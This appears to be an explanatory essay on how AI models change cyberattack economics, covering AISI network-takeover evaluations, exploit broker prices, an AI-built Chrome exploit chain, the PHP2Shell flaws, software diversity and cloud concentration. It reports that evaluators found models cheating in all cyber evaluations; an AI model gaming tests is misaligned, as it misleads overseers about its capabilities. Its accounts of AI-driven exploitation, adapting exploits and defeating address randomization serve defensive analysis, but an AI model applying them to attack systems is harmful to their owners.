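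Some software has almost no further defences behind the first flaw. A smart contract is a program on a public blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency, and anyone who finds the right mistake in it may be able to withdraw the money directly. Mythos had eight tries at each of twelve contracts that people had attacked in 2026, and it exploited all twelve in simulation, for a total of $35 million. Cheng and colleagues ran that test themselves, but the contrast with 18 out of 41 in V8 is about what one would expect if layered defences matter.

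### Simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether an AI model that already has access to a company network can take it over. The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about twenty machines in four segments. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert twenty hours.

In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had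 completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result by July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. Nobody can withdraw an open model or enforce safety filters on it after its release.

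All these networks were easy targets in that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended network. In May it planned to add active defences, but as of late October 2026 no post title on its blog mentioned results from a defended network. AISI also says it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be too high.

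Defenders could stop many attacks even with a small chance of detecting the intruder at each step. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that defenders noticed and removed the intruder, the intruder would get through all of them 19% of the time (0.95^32). A model that finishes 60% of its attempts when there are no defenders would then finish about 12%. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would finish 43%.

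Even 12% would be alarming. An attacker who already had a foothold in 100,000 company networks like this one would take over about 12,000 of them, far fewer than half but still a great many to rebuild at once. Some companies would also be more exposed than others. Chauvin worries most about small and medium-sized targets, whose weak defences mattered less when attackers lacked the time to target them. He expects AI-run intrusions to remain a problem long after the supply of flaws has run out. AISI's undefended network may be quite realistic for a small firm that has no technician to read alerts.

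## What exploit prices and bug bounties say about hardness

AISI can test AI models only on networks it has built itself. For the phones, browsers and firewalls that people actually use, the prices of working exploits are a rough substitute for such tests, because someone who spends months breaking into a product wants to be paid for that time. An iPhone exploit that sells for seventy times as much as a firewall exploit is probably harder to build, but not necessarily seventy times harder, because the price depends on a good deal besides the work.

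### Two kinds of buyer

Suppose a researcher finds the missing length check in Fenwick's login service and writes an exploit for it. If Fenwick has a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, it would pay her perhaps $10,000, publish a patch and credit her. She could instead sell the exploit to a broker, a company that resells exploits, mostly to governments. The broker might pay $100,000 on condition that she tells nobody, since the exploit loses much of its value once Fenwick publishes a patch.

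The highest prices are for full chains, which get through every layer of a device's protection. A zero-click chain needs no action from the victim and often arrives in a message, while a one-click chain needs the victim to open a link.

Zerodium was among the first brokers to publish its prices, according to *New zero-day startup offers $20 million*. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, tripled its top offer between 2019 and 2024. *Edge Under Siege*, a study of state espionage by the security company TrendAI, reproduces Crowdfense's price list from April 2026. The table compares such offers with what Apple and Google pay for bug reports.

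| Year | Buyer | Target | Highest price | Advertised or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million | Advertised |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million | Advertised |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million | Advertised |
| | | iPhone | $2 million | Advertised |
| | | WhatsApp or iMessage | $1.5 million | Advertised |
| 2019 | Apple | iPhone | $1 million | Advertised |
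| 2022 | Google | Android, five flaws | $605,000 | Paid |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million | Advertised |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone, by text message | $9 million | Advertised |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone | $20 million | Advertised |
| 2025 | Apple | iPhone | $2 million before bonuses | Advertised |
| 2025 | Google | Chrome's sandbox, one flaw | $250,000 | Paid |
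| April 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone, through iMessage | $7 million | Advertised |
| | | Android, through WhatsApp and similar | $5 million | Advertised |
| | | Safari on a phone, one click | $3.5 million | Advertised |
| | | Chrome on a phone, one click | $3 million | Advertised |
| April 2026 | Google | Security chip in Pixel phones | $1.5 million | Advertised |
| August 2026 | Google | Chrome on Windows, three flaws | $250,000 | Paid |

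Every figure of $1 million or more is an advertised maximum. The largest payment is Google's $605,000 for an Android exploit chain, which ForkLog calls a record for the company.

Brokers' actual purchases rarely become public. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million in 2023, citing "high demand on the market", as SecurityWeek reported. It paid far less in one known purchase. Miner World's *Рынок 0-day уязвимостей* recounts that Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight exploits developed for American intelligence and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. Stolen goods tend to sell for less, and some of the eight may have been for easier targets than phones, so the sale doesn't prove that the $20 million offer was insincere.

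### What goes into a price

Sellers' costs do affect exploit prices. In September 2019, Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. According to Security Affairs, Zerodium said this was because Android's security had improved so much that full exploit chains had become very hard and slow to develop.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of the security firm XBOW says in The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) that, before language models, a full Chrome exploit chain took a team of four about six to nine months. At a hypothetical $20,000 per person per month, that would cost $480,000 to $720,000, excluding failed projects. This is more than Google's top reward of $250,000 but less than the $1.5 million that Crowdfense offers for a desktop Chrome chain.

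One buyer offers six times as much as the other for a Chrome exploit, although Chrome is equally hard to break whoever is paying. For phone exploit chains, TrendAI finds that brokers offer 20 to 40 times the prizes at the hacking contests it runs. Some of the difference is payment for silence. In an announcement quoted by Security Affairs, Crowdfense asks for "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities". Some of it probably compensates for risk, because a researcher who reports a flaw to Google can publish the work afterwards, while one who sells to a broker may be breaking the law. The US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, so an American who sells to it now takes a much greater risk.

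Demand also differs between products. Google's threat analysts tracked 42 zero-days from 2025 for which they could say something about who used them first. They firmly attributed 15 to commercial spyware makers and 12 to governments, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. The spyware makers prefer phones and browsers. A phone holds its owner's messages and has a microphone and a location sensor, so spyware customers would pay a lot for a way in, even one that was easy to find, as long as nobody else was selling one.

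We therefore can't infer anything about a neglected router from the price of a phone chain. The broker Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a way to run code on a Cisco or Fortinet device, and $50,000 for a home router from D-Link or Netgear. Buying one exploit for each of the ten priced entries of this kind on its list would cost it $875,000, less than a fifth of what it offers for a single Android chain, although its customers would presumably pay more. TrendAI considers these exploits underpriced, because spies have used a single one against hundreds of victims. An attacker who wanted to get into company networks would start with such devices. Fenwick's server, which accepts messages from anyone on the internet, is more like them than like an iPhone.

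### Two predictions

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that AI agents can get past defences layer by layer. If so, the price of full exploit chains should fall along with the price of the flaws in them. The author's friend at a large vendor thinks the layers will hold, in which case single flaws should get cheap while full chains stay expensive.

In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, Jericho thinks the friend is more or less right about the memory-corruption exploits that sell for a million dollars, but wrong about most hacking. He points out that sandboxes and hardened memory don't stop an attacker who uses an injection flaw in a public website to reach the company's database. So even if exploit chains stayed expensive, AI could make a large part of the internet easier to attack.

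### Google's new rewards

In April 2026 Google changed its rewards much as the friend would have predicted. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome is now $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. Researchers noticed that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. The reward for a full Chrome exploit chain stayed at $250,000. Google raised its offer from $1 million to $1.5 million for a zero-click takeover of the security chip in Pixel phones that survives a restart. It also now gives priority to Android flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

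Google sets these prices itself, so they reflect what it wants to buy. It had been receiving a great many long reports produced with AI tools, and its own tools could already explain many bugs and suggest fixes. Google said in the announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, that it expects its total payments to rise in 2026 from a record $17.1 million in 2025. If the total rises despite the lower rewards, Google will be paying for many more reports.

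Other evidence suggests that single flaws have become cheap. Google (2026) lists 327 security fixes in one Chrome release in August. AI Central reports that depthfirst, a security startup, spent about $1,000 on computing to find 21 flaws in FFmpeg, or less than $50 each. FFmpeg has much weaker defences than Chrome, though, and most of its flaws would need a lot more work before anyone could use them.

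The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January because the money attracted worthless reports written with AI, not because flaws had become easy to find. People kept finding real vulnerabilities in curl without payment from the project. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, also paused new submissions because AI-assisted reports were arriving faster than it could handle them. Closed bounties are better evidence of how much work it takes to review reports than of how hard it is to find flaws.

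### More exploits than prizes

At Pwn2Own, a contest run by TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, researchers attack fully updated products on stage, and the makers then have 90 days to publish patches. The Berlin contest paid $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days in 2025 (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*) and $1,298,250 for 47 in May 2026 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The average payment per zero-day fell from about $38,500 to $27,600.

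The organisers had set the prizes in March and had raised those for browsers, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that exploits fell in price. The average fell partly because later rounds pay less. On Windows 11, the first successful exploit earned $30,000, the next two $15,000 each, and one in the fifth round $7,500. Many targets were also new AI programs, which may have been easier to break than browsers.

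The number of people who wanted to enter Pwn2Own is more informative. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports a 450% rise in vulnerability submissions. For the first time in the contest's 19 years, the organisers turned away researchers with working zero-day chains, some of whom published their findings instead. A glut like this would have lowered prices in an ordinary market, but the prizes were fixed, so the organisers closed registration early.

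TrendAI says that most contestants used AI agents to find flaws and develop exploits. Contestants still earned far more for difficult targets than for easy ones. One team received $200,000 for breaking out of a virtual machine on VMware's ESXi and into another on the same host. Childs lists a $175,000 award for a sandbox escape in Microsoft's Edge browser that combined four logic flaws.

### A chain in six days

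Google decided in April to leave the reward for the Chrome chain at $250,000. In August, Dolan-Gavitt built such a chain in six days by directing AI agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The chain used three previously unknown flaws to run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. Google paid the full reward. XBOW says the AI charges were about $40,000. With a week of Dolan-Gavitt's time at the invented salary, the total cost was about $45,000, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a team of four without AI.

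The six days leave out a lot of preparation. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. It also built the exploit from interchangeable parts, which saved one version when Google turned out to already know about a flaw it relied on. The agents searched the code and wrote the first drafts, but people chose the targets, questioned the results and decided which flaws to combine. Few criminals have the experience to do this, but a team that has it probably spends less on its next chain.

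Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a slower but successful effort by less experienced people. Three researchers working part-time took about three months to build a chain of five Chrome flaws and earned $117,000. The one who found the flaws had almost no background in browsers. Calif estimates that leading security firms used to need six months to a year of full-time work to build such a chain. The team's chain ended in Chrome's graphics process, so it gave less control than XBOW's.

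These two cases count against the prediction that layers will keep chains expensive. The cost of a Chrome chain has fallen a lot for at least one skilled team, although the price has not. A reward more than five times the cost should attract other teams, and if many of them succeed, Google will have to pay it often or cut it. Google was still offering $250,000 in mid-October.

### Brokers and criminals since Mythos

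The prices criminals pay for exploits had not fallen by August either, according to figures from the Russian security company BI.ZONE in CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Exploits for known flaws in website software cost $500 to $10,000. Zero-days in corporate equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. BI.ZONE says this is because well-known AI tools cannot yet write a finished exploit, so attackers still have to buy from specialists. As a general claim, this conflicts with the tests of GPT-5.2 and Mythos, but many criminals may lack the skill to get such results, or access to a model that will write exploits.

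Asking prices are weak evidence of hardness. BI.ZONE gives no independent confirmation that the zero-days in its survey of criminal advertisements work as described (Antipov, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, 2026). In March a seller asked $220,000 for a Windows "zero-day" that Microsoft had patched in February (Kundu, *Hackers are selling a critical Windows zero-day exploit for $220,000*). Another offer was for a complete iPhone exploit chain at $17,000 (Positive Technologies, *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS*, 2026). Crowdfense was advertising up to $7 million for such a chain, so the seller was probably lying about what this one could do.

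Brokers' prices for the hardest targets would be a better test, but no broker seems to have published a new list since Mythos. Crowdfense's top offers for iPhone and Android chains in April 2026 were the same as in 2024, so the company may not update its list often.

Even a large price cut might not mean that phones had become easier to break into, because buyers also care how long an exploit will last. Suppose an exploit chain is worth $500,000 a month to its buyer, and each month there is a 10% chance that the phone's maker fixes one of the flaws it uses. The chain lasts ten months on average and is worth about $5 million. If AI helps the maker find flaws faster and the monthly chance rises to 20%, the chain lasts five months on average and is worth about $2.5 million, so its price could halve.

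## Shared software, single flaws with wide reach, and diversity as a defence

An exploit is worth more when it works on more machines. Nobody would pay millions of dollars for an iPhone exploit chain if every iPhone ran different software. An attacker who wants control instead of money also gains more from an exploit that works on more machines, so the fourth premise, that one flaw reaches many machines, depends on how much software the world shares.

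### The case against monoculture

In 2003 seven security experts, including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier, published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft, whose operating systems then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. The idea of a monoculture comes from farming, where a disease that can kill one plant in a field of identical plants can kill them all. As Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise the argument, a program's flaws become more dangerous as its market share grows, because every machine running it has the same flaws. *CyberInsecurity* proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a government or a critical industry.

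The economics of software favour shared programs over diversity. Writing a program is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so the seller with the most customers can charge the least. Customers also prefer the popular product because their colleagues can open its files and new employees already know how to use it. Companies that write their own programs build them from free libraries, since writing a replacement would take months. Each of these choices is sensible for whoever makes it, but nobody is charged for the added risk that everyone will fail together.

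Shared software has an advantage for security, because a single patch repairs it for everybody and thousands of users can split the cost of reviewing it. In practice, users often leave the funding to others. PHP is the programming language behind about 71% of websites, but the foundation that maintains it has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). People had known since 2024 about the error that led to PHP's worst flaws, but work on a fix "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months".

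Diversity can also make a company less secure even when it benefits the country as a whole. Suppose there are two makes of firewall, and each has an independent 10% chance of an open flaw in a given year. A company that uses one make at every office has a 10% chance of having all its offices exposed. If it uses one make at some offices and the other make at the rest, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that at least some offices are exposed rises to 19%. An intruder who needs only one office to reach the company's files is almost twice as likely to get in.

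### Worms that took nearly everything

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 web servers running Microsoft's software in less than 14 hours. In January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software and spread much faster. It fitted into one network packet, and each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as quickly as its connection allowed. At first infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, which numbered at least 75,000.

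Microsoft had published a patch six months before Slammer spread. The worm needed no adjustment from one unpatched machine to the next, because Windows then loaded a program's code at the same addresses everywhere. The worm carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service and delayed flights.

A program doesn't have to be popular for this to happen. In March 2004 the Witty worm attacked security products from a single company and infected about 12,000 machines, reaching most of the vulnerable ones in about 45 minutes. A limit on market share would not have protected the company's customers.

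The table compares two of these worms with two recent flaws in much more widely used software. The first two percentages are based on estimates of how many computers were on the internet at the time.

| | Systems exposed | Share of those that attackers took | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | At least 0.3% of computers on the internet | Probably most | 14 hours |
| Slammer, 2003 | About 0.04% of computers on the internet | More than 90% | Ten minutes |
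| Log4Shell, 2021 | Probably hundreds of millions of devices | Unknown, but lower than experts had predicted | Months |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Up to about 70% of websites | Far below 0.1%, as far as anyone knows | Three weeks |

The worms infected nearly every machine they could reach, but those machines were a tiny part of the internet. The recent flaws exposed far more machines, and attackers compromised a much smaller share of them.

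Log4Shell is the harder of the two to explain, because it was easy to exploit. The logging library Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch and run code, so an attacker only had to get the right text logged. According to TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the first public demonstrations let people reproduce the attack very quickly. In July 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that attackers had nevertheless used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but noted that there was little data. Different programs pass different text to Log4j, so attackers had to do some work for each product. They concentrated on products that many organisations ran in the same form, such as VMware Horizon, which gives staff remote access to their desktops.

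### Millions of servers and a handful of break-ins

PHP2Shell is a pair of memory-safety flaws in PHP. If PHP runs out of memory in the middle of a request, its clean-up code can treat half-built data as finished, and an attacker can use this to run code on the server without logging in. At least one of the flaws is in almost every PHP version since 5.4, released in 2012.

According to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), Ryan Austin of Calif discovered several ways to attack PHP on 1 August, and the security company Wiz independently found the first flaw on 19 August. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This fits Chauvin's expectation that people who search the same code with the same model will find many of the same flaws. Someone else may also have found the flaws, since Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts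 to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches came out.

The release on 21 October caused a panic. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont predicted "a mass of incidents" in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider switching off anything they couldn't repair at once, and London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Attackers made millions of attempts, but three weeks later ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

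Most of those belonged to one campaign against Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose administration pages run on PHP. The security company Dream reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' logs. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the attackers found 19,000 of these firewalls on the internet, picked 240 as targets and got into 24. They also took over a management server on a network linked to the US government.

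Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* describes how the attackers obtained the firewalls' software, worked out how nine versions of it arrange memory, and tested their exploit in a laboratory. Each attack then took less than 15 minutes, but only about one attempt in ten succeeded. The attackers had found a smaller monoculture within the large one, a set of nearly identical machines that were worth tailoring the exploit to.

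For most other PHP servers, nobody seems to have made that effort. An attacker needs to know the memory layout of the target's particular build of PHP, and can't easily discover it remotely without crashing the program. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* cites a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, in which the most common version, 7.4.33, accounted for only about 16% of services that reveal their version (6.7 million of roughly 43 million). Different suppliers also compile the same version differently. Years of neglected updates had accidentally given the web some of the diversity that Geer wanted, but had also left about 24 million services on versions that no longer get regular patches.

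The published numbers exaggerate the gap between exposure and compromise. Censys counted 32.5 million vulnerable services about a week after the release, but it relies on the version each server reports. Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the version number, as Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) explains, so the count can include repaired servers. More than 60 million other services hide their version. Not all of the attempts are attacks, either. Fastly, which filters web traffic, reports in *PHP2Shell* that about a third of the requests from tools named after the flaw were labelled by their senders as defensive checks.

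Break-ins, however, usually surface weeks or months later, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. But the gap between the 25 machines taken over in Dream's investigation and the 42 million services that Censys had seen reporting a vulnerable version is too wide for measurement errors to explain. Even if attackers had taken over a thousand times as many machines, that would be about 0.06% of those services.

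Barriers such as closed administration pages account for some of it, and motive and skill probably matter too. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, by the security company Hacktron, points out that stolen data are hard to turn into money, and suggests that most criminals lack access to the models that could write a reliable exploit. Slammer's author faced neither problem, since one packet worked everywhere and the worm wasn't meant to make money.

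### An outage without an attacker

Shared software can also fail on many machines at once by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' Windows machines. The file made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed. The program runs inside the Windows kernel, so its failure crashed the whole machine, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

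CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations, so the crashes led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

No attacker has come close to this with PHP2Shell, although PHP runs on far more servers than CrowdStrike's software does. CrowdStrike's customers had given it direct access to their machines, so it didn't have to find them, get past a firewall or adapt anything. Customers could delay new versions of the program but not these update files. An attacker who controlled such an update system could reach the same machines just as fast, and could run code on them instead of crashing them.

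Releasing updates in stages limits both dangers. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. An attacker might get around this by making a malicious update behave normally until every machine has it.

### Hiding the addresses

Slammer could use the same memory addresses on every machine. Address-space randomization loads each block of a program's code at a random position in memory, which an attacker has to guess.

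In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues measured how much guessing this took on 32-bit Linux. The position had 16 bits of uncertainty, which gives 2^16 or 65,536 possibilities. They attacked the Apache web server, which handles requests in separate worker processes. A wrong guess crashed a worker, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. They could therefore rule out one position after another, which takes

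(65,536 + 1) / 2 ≈ 33,000

guesses on average. Their attack succeeded after 216 seconds on average. Choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the work, because each guess would then have a 1 in 65,536 chance and the attacker would need 65,536 guesses on average.

64-bit machines have more room to randomise where code and data sit in memory. Linux commonly uses 28 bits of randomness on them, which gives 4,096 times as many possible positions as 16 bits. At the speed of the 2004 attack, guessing the right position would take about ten days and crash the worker process about 134 million times, so the operator should notice.

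Attackers seldom need to guess, though, if a flaw lets them read a little of the program's memory, because one leaked address can remove all 28 bits of uncertainty. Randomization moves each block of code as a whole, so the distances inside it stay the same. Suppose an attacker knows that in this build a certain function starts 5,000 bytes into the block. If a leak reveals the function's current address, the attacker can subtract 5,000 to find the start of the block, and from that work out the address of everything else in it.

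PHP2Shell followed this course. In TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security attributes part of the delay in successful attacks to randomization but expects exploits to improve. VulnCheck announced an exploit that leaks memory and then runs code, and IlSoftware.it's *PHP2Shell supera anche ASLR* (2026) reports that it worked without changes on PHP 8.4.10 to 8.4.26. If it also works on builds from different suppliers, the accidental diversity of PHP servers protects them less than the first three weeks suggested.

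### Making every copy different

A compiler can vary the distances as well. It can build a different program for each customer from the same source code by reordering functions or adding instructions that do nothing. One leaked address then reveals much less about where the rest of the code is. In 2013 Andrei Homescu and colleagues found that adding do-nothing instructions slowed programs by up to 25%, but by only about 1% if the compiler kept most of them out of the code that runs most often. Software makers also can't test every copy and have more trouble comparing crash reports.

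Another method is to run two variants of a program side by side on the same input. Benjamin Cox and colleagues built such a system in 2006, in which no memory address was valid in both variants. An attack that relies on a particular address can work in only one variant. The other crashes, and a monitor then stops both. The design doesn't rely on a secret memory layout, so a leaked address doesn't help the attacker. It roughly halved the data a busy web server could deliver, because the computer does nearly all the work twice.

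Moving-target defence keeps changing a system while it runs. In 2015, David Bigelow and colleagues described a version that moves a program's code whenever the program is about to read input after sending output. Any address an attacker learns from the output is therefore out of date before the program reads the attacker's next message. The average slowdown was 2.1% on tests that mostly calculate and seldom communicate, so a web server would probably slow down more.

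A company can do something similar with whole machines, for example by replacing every server with a clean copy once an hour. If an attack takes 15 minutes, the intruder would then control a server for at most about 45 minutes at a time. But the intruder could reuse the same exploit after each replacement, and would keep any passwords stolen earlier.

None of these methods helps against logic flaws, which don't depend on memory addresses. The text that triggered Log4Shell would have worked on every variant, and so would an attack on Fenwick's password page.

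People have to write a program more than once to avoid sharing a logic flaw, and even that helps less than one would hope. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version was run on a million test inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, several failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

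### Ten variants against a fast attacker

Suppose Fenwick compiles its login service in ten variants and gives each to 3,000 customers. An exploit for one variant would work on 3,000 servers instead of 30,000. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to adapt the exploit to the other nine.

Hacktron tested this by giving five AI models a working PHP2Shell exploit for one kind of server and asking them to adapt it to another. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. The other three, all open models, had failed after more than 18 hours. The test covered one new target and apparently one run per model, so the times are only a rough guide. In a public contest that same week, someone broke into a deliberately vulnerable server after about 19 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could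 break into an unpatched server*.

The table compares $100 per variant with an invented $20,000 for a human expert, and assumes that the attacker wants all thirty thousand servers.

| Variants | Servers that run each one | Adapting by hand | Adapting with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | $20,000 | $100 |
| 10 | 3,000 | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | $20 million | $100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | $600 million | $3 million |

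A criminal gang that had to pay experts might look for an easier target if it faced ten variants of a piece of software. The variants make almost no difference to an attacker who has a model like Mythos, and they add little delay because ten copies of the model can work on them at once. The attackers who prepared for nine versions of the firewall software had already overcome about this much diversity.

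Giving every machine its own software variant still offers some protection. At $100 each, adapting an exploit to the 32.5 million vulnerable PHP services would cost $3.25 billion, more than the $1 billion allowed in the test for broad penetrability proposed earlier. At $10 each, it would cost $325 million, which is within that limit. The protection therefore depends on the price of adaptation, which has been falling quickly. It also matters least where the stakes are highest, because an attacker targeting three particular control centres would readily pay for three adaptations.

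I think the more lasting benefit of variety is that it can keep attackers from practising in private, which Heelan considers so important. Without a copy of the target's variant, they have to experiment on the live server, where wrong guesses crash programs and leave traces for any defender who looks.

### Software written for one customer

Schneier expects AI to make software much more varied as a side effect. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026), he describes "instant software", programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or company, who may delete them after use. An attacker would generally have no copy to study, and a flaw would expose only one customer, and only until they deleted the program. Schneier admits that much of this software will stay on networks for a long time, and that attackers will be able to study whatever people upload to shared libraries.

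The obvious objection to diversity as a defence is that custom software nobody has reviewed adds flaws. Schneier himself writes that the instant software AI produces today is generally full of vulnerabilities, because AI writes insecure code and the people who ask for it don't understand security. A popular library has many users who might notice a mistake, whereas the only user of a custom program may never read its code. Schneier hopes AI will learn to find and repair the flaws as it writes. That might work, since the tools that search curl and Firefox for flaws can search a small custom program very cheaply, but somebody has to run them.

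The programs may also be less varied than they look. If a few AI models write most of them, companies that make similar requests may get programs with similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students made similar mistakes when working from one specification. An attacker without a copy of a company's booking system could ask the same model to write a booking system and look for flaws in the result. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would work.

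Instant software would also run on shared languages, libraries and operating systems. Millions of PHP websites already run code written for one customer, but PHP2Shell still exposed them, because on some servers a single request could trigger the attack before any of the website's own code ran.

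## Concentration of computing in large clouds

Companies that rent servers from a cloud provider run their programs, even custom ones, on shared computers owned by one of a few firms. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure from July to September 2026, of which 26% went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), 19% to Microsoft, 16% to Google, and 4% each to Oracle and Alibaba (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

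The top three therefore have 61% of the market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) also gives their combined share as 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2025, so it has barely changed while the market has more than doubled. Estimates vary, however, and in October 2025 CBS News cited the research firm Gartner's figure of 38% for AWS, when Synergy's was 29%.

A provider's share of cloud spending differs from its share of the world's computing. About a third of cloud spending now goes to AI services, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes an analyst's estimate that clouds ran 36% of all workloads in 2025, the same share that companies ran on their own premises. If workloads were split between providers in proportion to spending, the top three ran about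 23% of all workloads.

### What customers of a cloud share

Suppose Fenwick stops selling a program for other firms to install and instead runs it for them on machines rented from a cloud provider. It then relies on three parts of the provider's system. The hypervisor keeps Fenwick's virtual machines separate from other customers', though hardware attacks such as Spectre can sometimes read the data of other customers on the same physical computer. The control plane creates, configures and deletes machines on request. The identity service checks who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. After a successful login, it issues a token that the provider's other services accept for a limited time in place of a password.

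An attacker who took over the control plane, or who could forge tokens, wouldn't need to find a flaw in Fenwick's program, and could also attack customers on any number of computers. AWS (2021) says it runs its authorization services and parts of its control plane on an internal network, while customers' applications run on the main one. Microsoft calls the area that belongs to one customer a tenant. A cross-tenant flaw lets someone in one tenant act inside another.

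The provider has to secure the buildings, the hardware and these three parts. Fenwick still has to secure its own program, data and accounts, so moving to the cloud does not fix the missing length check in its login service. Cloud break-ins that become public usually result from failures in the customer's part, such as a stolen employee password or files left open to everyone. That is some evidence that providers do their part better, but providers can also fix their own mistakes without telling anyone.

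### One repair for everybody

When Fenwick sold its program, it could publish a patch but had to rely on its thirty thousand customers to install it, and some never did. Now that it hosts the program, it can fix a flaw for all of them in one night. Cloud providers can do the same with their hypervisors and identity services. They have usually fixed a flaw in these systems by the time it becomes public, so an attacker can seldom use an n-day and needs a zero-day instead.

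Providers also have their own source code, which most attackers lack, so they can probably find a larger share of the flaws. Anthropic, which sells the tools involved, reports that Oracle now finds and fixes flaws in its products and cloud several times faster than before. It also says that companies used its scanning product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It plausibly explains that they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

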